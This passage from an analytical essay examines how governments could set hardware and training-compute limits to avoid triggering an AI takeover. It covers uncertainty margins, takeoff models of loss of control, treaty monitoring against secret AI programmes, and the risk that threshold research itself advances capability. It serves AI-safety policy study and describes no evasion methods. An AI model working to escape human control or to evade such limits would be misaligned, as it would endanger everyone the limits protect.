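The margin is 12.4 orders of magnitude if s is 4 orders of magnitude, and 3.1 if s is 1. Each time researchers reduce s by 1, people can use hardware about 1,200 times more powerful.

A margin of 12.4 orders of magnitude is almost exactly Cogliati's factor of 2.4 trillion, but he measures from a level he considers almost certainly dangerous, not from a best estimate. If he is 99.9% sure at each end, his two machines are 6.18 standard deviations apart, and s is only 2. The best estimate is then halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 39 gigaFLOP/s, the speed of three Raspberry Pis. This leaves a margin of 6.2 orders below the best estimate and is consistent with Cogliati being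 unable to decide whether a Raspberry Pi is safe.

Training compute is more uncertain. The medians of Cotra's six biological anchors, with the weights she gave them, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Each median is also uncertain, so an s of 4 is reasonable.

The margin also depends heavily on the accepted risk. With s at 4, a government that accepted a 1% chance would need a margin of 9.3 orders of magnitude, and one that accepted only a one-in-a-million chance would need 19. A theory of takeoff can't determine how much risk to accept. The chance of a catastrophe could also be lower than the 0.1%, because somebody would still have to find the dangerous program and run it, or higher, because people might break the limit.

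### Why the largest uncertainty comes first

Several things make the threshold uncertain. Somebody might find a completely different kind of algorithm. Even for algorithms like today's, nobody knows how much hardware a dangerous AI would need. Algorithms will improve by an unknown amount while the limit is in force, and people may join more or fewer permitted computers together than the government expects.

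If these errors are independent, their squares add up. With standard deviations of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the total is:

s = √(3² + 2² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = √15.5 ≈ 3.94

The margin is then 12.2 orders of magnitude. It covers only the uncertainty, so the best estimate must already include the progress and clustering that the government expects.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Margin if researchers halve it | Margin if they eliminate it |
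|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown algorithms | 3 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Hardware requirements | 2 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Clustering | 0.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Halving the uncertainty about unknown algorithms would allow hardware about 1,000 times more powerful. Learning everything about clustering would allow hardware only about 25% more powerful. Even perfect knowledge of clustering, algorithmic progress and hardware requirements would leave a margin of 9.3 orders of magnitude, slightly wider than the margin left by only halving the uncertainty about unknown algorithms.

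Squaring gives the larger parts more weight in the total. Unknown algorithms contribute 9 of the 15.5, while clustering contributes 0.25. Once researchers halve the part from unknown algorithms, hardware requirements become the largest part, and halving that too reduces the margin to 7.4.

Suppose the best estimate of the threshold is 10^32 FLOP of training. A margin of 12.2 orders of magnitude puts the limit at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which nobody could enforce because one H100 can do that much training in less than a day. If one advance in theory narrowed the margin to 9.1 orders, the limit would rise to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is between the two training thresholds in MIRI's proposed agreement.

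### If the bell curve is wrong

Assuming that the errors are independent is generous, because a new kind of algorithm would lower the threshold and probably also speed up later progress by giving researchers something new to improve. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, s would be 5.7 and the margin 17.5 orders of magnitude. If all the errors were perfectly correlated, the margin would be 21.6 orders. Small uncertainties also matter more when errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, eliminating the uncertainty about clustering would narrow the margin by an order of magnitude.

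A bell curve also makes large surprises very rare, which may be wrong for a subject people understand so poorly. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the curve is right, and a 1% chance that the threshold could be anywhere in the 20 orders of magnitude below the best estimate. The margin then has to be about 18 orders, because there is a 0.1% chance that the threshold is in the lowest 2 of those 20 orders, and 0.1% is the most risk the government accepts.

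In that case, halving the bell curve's uncertainty about unknown algorithms would hardly change the margin. To narrow it, researchers would have to make the 1% possibility less likely. If they reduced its probability to 0.05%, for example by proving that most tiny machines are too weak, the margin would fall to about 12.4 orders of magnitude. A government that worries about such surprises should therefore fund attempts to rule them out, even if those attempts don't improve its best estimate.

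### What researchers could find out safely

Unknown algorithms are the hardest part to study. A proof that any dangerous program needs at least a certain amount of memory and time would cut off the low end of the curve. Legg's theorem on prediction is a start, but it is still far from giving a usable number. Mathematicians would have to do this work, and such a proof would not show anyone how to build a dangerous program.

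Researchers could also measure how far hardware requirements fall after the first success at a task. In chess, they fell by two to three orders of magnitude. Measuring this for dozens of tasks would show how often a later algorithm needs a thousand or a million times less hardware than the first one that worked. Researchers could then replace the guessed standard deviation of 3 with one based on data, although AGI might not behave like the tasks they chose.

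Cogliati (2025) compares current AI development to experimenting with 15 kilovolts when people understand so little about safety that they should be using 5 volts. Running small programs on small computers is much closer to 5 volts. His plan starts with research on the limits, before any move to shut down chip factories.

Much of the useful work on hardware requirements needs only existing models. Researchers could measure how quickly people recognise AI-written text, and how time horizons grow with compute in more families of models. Testing directly whether a model can learn month-long projects from little feedback would be more dangerous, because researchers would have to train a model that might succeed.

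The part of the margin that covers algorithmic progress may be the easiest to reduce, since companies already have the records. Algorithmic progress was also the largest source of uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A government can reduce this part without research by reviewing its limit more often. If the rate of progress is steady but unknown, an uncertainty of 1.5 orders of magnitude over five years is 0.3 over one year. Yearly reviews would therefore cut the margin in the example from 12.2 to 11.3 orders.

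Clustering is mostly a question for engineers. They could connect hundreds of weak computers over ordinary networks, train a small, harmless model, and measure how much of the computers' speed they can use. That measurement could replace Cogliati's factor of a thousand, but by itself it would barely change the limit.

### Rules calculated from a takeoff model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has used a takeoff model to calculate rules for AI companies and governments. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay.

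In the model, takeoff begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. It ends when AI dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Gan takes these figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as estimates. The monthly hazard is:

hazard = (danger of running the current AI + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

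S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard.

Without any safety knowledge, just running the final AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the proposed ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months for the whole takeoff, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 that a rival might need to catch up. If safety research might be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can guarantee both staying under the ceiling and finishing within 30 months.

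If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69% of the assumed level, Gan has a plan that works. The company spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original development path while using its spare computing for more safety research. At the lowest productivity the plan allows for, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, another plan would reduce customers' loss to 4.1%, with the same worst-case risk.

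Better evidence therefore lowers the cost of safety in this model even if the technology stays the same. The same thing happens when a hardware margin narrows, because in both cases a regulator has to plan for the worst possibility it cannot rule out.

But Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces such a hazard. The plan also depends on the company's stock of chips doubling every six months, so that after a year's delay, an eighth of the new stock can do the development work that would have taken half of the old one. A strict hardware limit would remove that advantage.

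Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers where the extra computing for safety should come from. Under the main assumptions, customers lose less by giving up computing than by having AI development slowed, if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing after takeoff. Otherwise, they lose less if some of the extra computing comes from capability research.

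Theory shows that this dividing line is the same whether the full-speed risk is 75% or 25%, so a regulator can use it without settling the experts' wide disagreement about the risk. The amount of safety gained still depends on the full-speed risk. At the main budget, taking computing from customers early on lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Even if every company had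 to spend 25% of its computing on safety, racing would leave a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% under the common rule.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Governments also need to know how closely to watch each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind keeps working in secret from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, a secret project that starts after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

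Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats without the other finding out in time. If the other country does find out, it restarts its own programme, and the payoff is 1.0. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay if:

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

So p has to be at least 32%. As the time needed to catch up gets shorter, inspectors have to look harder to keep p that high. Under Gan's main assumptions, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Without that saving, the limit is 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it.

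These dates depend on national payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. Under the much higher risks from the takeoff model, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race.

The response time shrinks because the countries keep accumulating chips. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep it from shrinking, unless secret research made the algorithms more efficient. Governments therefore have a reason to cap hardware during a pause even if nobody knows the dangerous threshold.

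All four papers use the same basic model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also assume that AI can already automate software engineering, and they take the growth of computing as given. Gan calculates what to do during a takeoff, not how much hardware would start one, so a regulator would still need a separate estimate of that threshold to choose a hardware limit.

### Is the line worth finding?

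Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't think people should try to find exactly how large a data centre can safely be. On the book's website, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that a limit that is too low would hamper only a few people with interesting projects, since nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, whereas a limit that is too high would mean everyone dies.

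The calculation above supports their caution. In the example with four sources of uncertainty, lowering the limit by another factor of ten reduces the chance that the threshold is below it from 0.1% to 0.04%. If everyone would die whenever the limit was too high, that reduction would save more than four million lives on average, and few people would consider access to nine H100s worth that many lives.

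This argument does not explain why the limit should be eight. Eight H100s do about 8 petaFLOP/s, roughly 100 times Watson's speed and 300 billion times that of a Commodore 64. If a lower limit is always worth the sacrifice, the argument also applies to four H100s, then to gaming cards, and eventually to pocket calculators. Choosing a limit requires at least a rough idea of where the danger begins and what people would lose from the next reduction. Yudkowsky and Soares choose a level at which the loss is still small.

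That burden will grow if algorithms keep improving. Proponents of the limit acknowledge that AI will not always need enormous computing power, and that people might learn enough from existing models to invent more efficient algorithms. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, a limit of eight H100s would have to fall to about one RTX 4090 after four years to keep the same margin. A government would then have to restrict ordinary gamers' computers. The proponents also want a ban on AI research, which would delay this tightening if the ban worked.

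Much lower limits would affect almost everybody. Cogliati writes in *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI* that an immediate ban on powerful computers would throw the world into chaos, and that people need computing to protect themselves from other dangers. Still, he would gladly exchange his computer with 24 GB of memory for one with 512 KB and a floppy drive if that removed the risk of human extinction.

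He also estimates what factories would still be allowed to make. A desktop computer as powerful as a Commodore 64 needs chips with features of about 10 micrometres, while one as powerful as a Cray-1 needs about 0.35, the same as Intel's Pentium Pro. The MIRI proposal he discusses in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* concerns chips made with much finer processes, 28 nanometres or less. A theory that showed which of these levels is safe would determine whether the chip industry loses its newest products or nearly everything it has learned since the 1970s.

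Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that nobody needs to know whether the line is at eight H100s or nine. But an error of three or six orders of magnitude would matter, and better theory might remove errors of that size. Governments don't have to wait for that theory. They could adopt a low limit while doing so is easy and use the time to find out whether it has to fall further.

### Testing a theory without crossing the line

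A theory of takeoff could make correct predictions about weak AI and then fail for strong AI. Unlike nuclear engineers, theorists have no experiments at the threshold to test the theory against.

This matters less for a very cautious limit, because the evidence only has to be reliable at the limit, not at the threshold. To raise the limit from the Commodore 64 to the Cray-1, for example, researchers need to show only that a Cray-1 is too weak to be dangerous. They can run as many experiments as they like on machines that powerful without getting near the level that most people consider dangerous. They would still need theory, because experiments can't cover programs that nobody has written.

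Theorists could also test their theory without building an AGI by committing to predictions in advance. For example, they might state the minimum memory a program needs to design a self-copying pattern for an unfamiliar grid, then let others try to do it with less. If programmers repeatedly succeed, the theory is wrong.

A government should keep part of its margin for mistakes that nobody has found, as nuclear regulators do. If the uncertainty from those mistakes has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the total margin cannot fall below 3.1 orders of magnitude, however much researchers learn about everything else.

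### When research on the threshold is itself dangerous

A search for the least hardware an AI needs is also a search for more efficient AI. Suppose a project halves the uncertainty about unknown algorithms, which narrows the margin by about 3 orders of magnitude. If it also finds an algorithm that needs 1,000 times less computing, and the algorithm leaks, the threshold falls by the same amount, so the limit has to stay where it was. If the leaked algorithm were even more efficient, the research would have done more harm than good.

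For this reason, researchers should prefer work that sets lower bounds on the hardware an AI needs. A proof that no program can perform a given task in 64 KiB is much safer to publish than a program that performs it in 65 KiB. Measurements from past training runs and tests of clusters also add little to anyone's ability to build AI. Experiments with general learning algorithms on tiny computers are less clearly safe, and a detailed explanation of how the brain learns could be the discovery Byrnes worries about.

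The two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. Gan points out that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share of safety computing before knowing how well safety research works usually loses little, except mainly when safety work also advances capability. Threshold research has the same problem, so its supervisors would have to judge each project by what it might reveal, and sometimes publish only the resulting limit.

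A published threshold could also help people who want to break the rules, because it would tell them how much hardware to collect. A large remaining margin offers some protection, since a government can announce the limit without revealing its best estimate of the threshold.

### If the answer is a lower limit

Better theory will not necessarily allow faster computers. Suppose researchers concluded that Byrnes is right and that somebody could train a superintelligence with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and suppose s fell to 1. The margin would shrink from 12.2 orders of magnitude to 3.1, but the limit would be only 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, lower than the 6 × 10^19 in the earlier example.

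We can estimate the chance that the research would lower the limit. Before the research, the variance (the square of s) is 15.5 in the example. Halving the uncertainty about unknown algorithms leaves 8.75, so the other 6.75 is the expected variance of the change in the best estimate. The change therefore has a standard deviation of √6.75, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude. The narrower margin raises the limit by about 3 orders, so the limit ends up lower only if the best estimate falls by more than that, which has about a one-in-eight chance of happening.

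The research would be most valuable in those cases, because the old limit would have been riskier than the government believed. Even if the government could not enforce the new limit, it would know that it had to stop people from developing the dangerous algorithms or find some other protection.

The international agency that Keep the Future Human proposes could also raise its computing limit if that was safe, for example because developers could prove their systems safe. Raising a limit would be easier than lowering one, because raising it only requires permission to make or buy more chips, while lowering it means finding and confiscating chips that people already own. An agency that expects its estimates to change therefore has another reason to start low.
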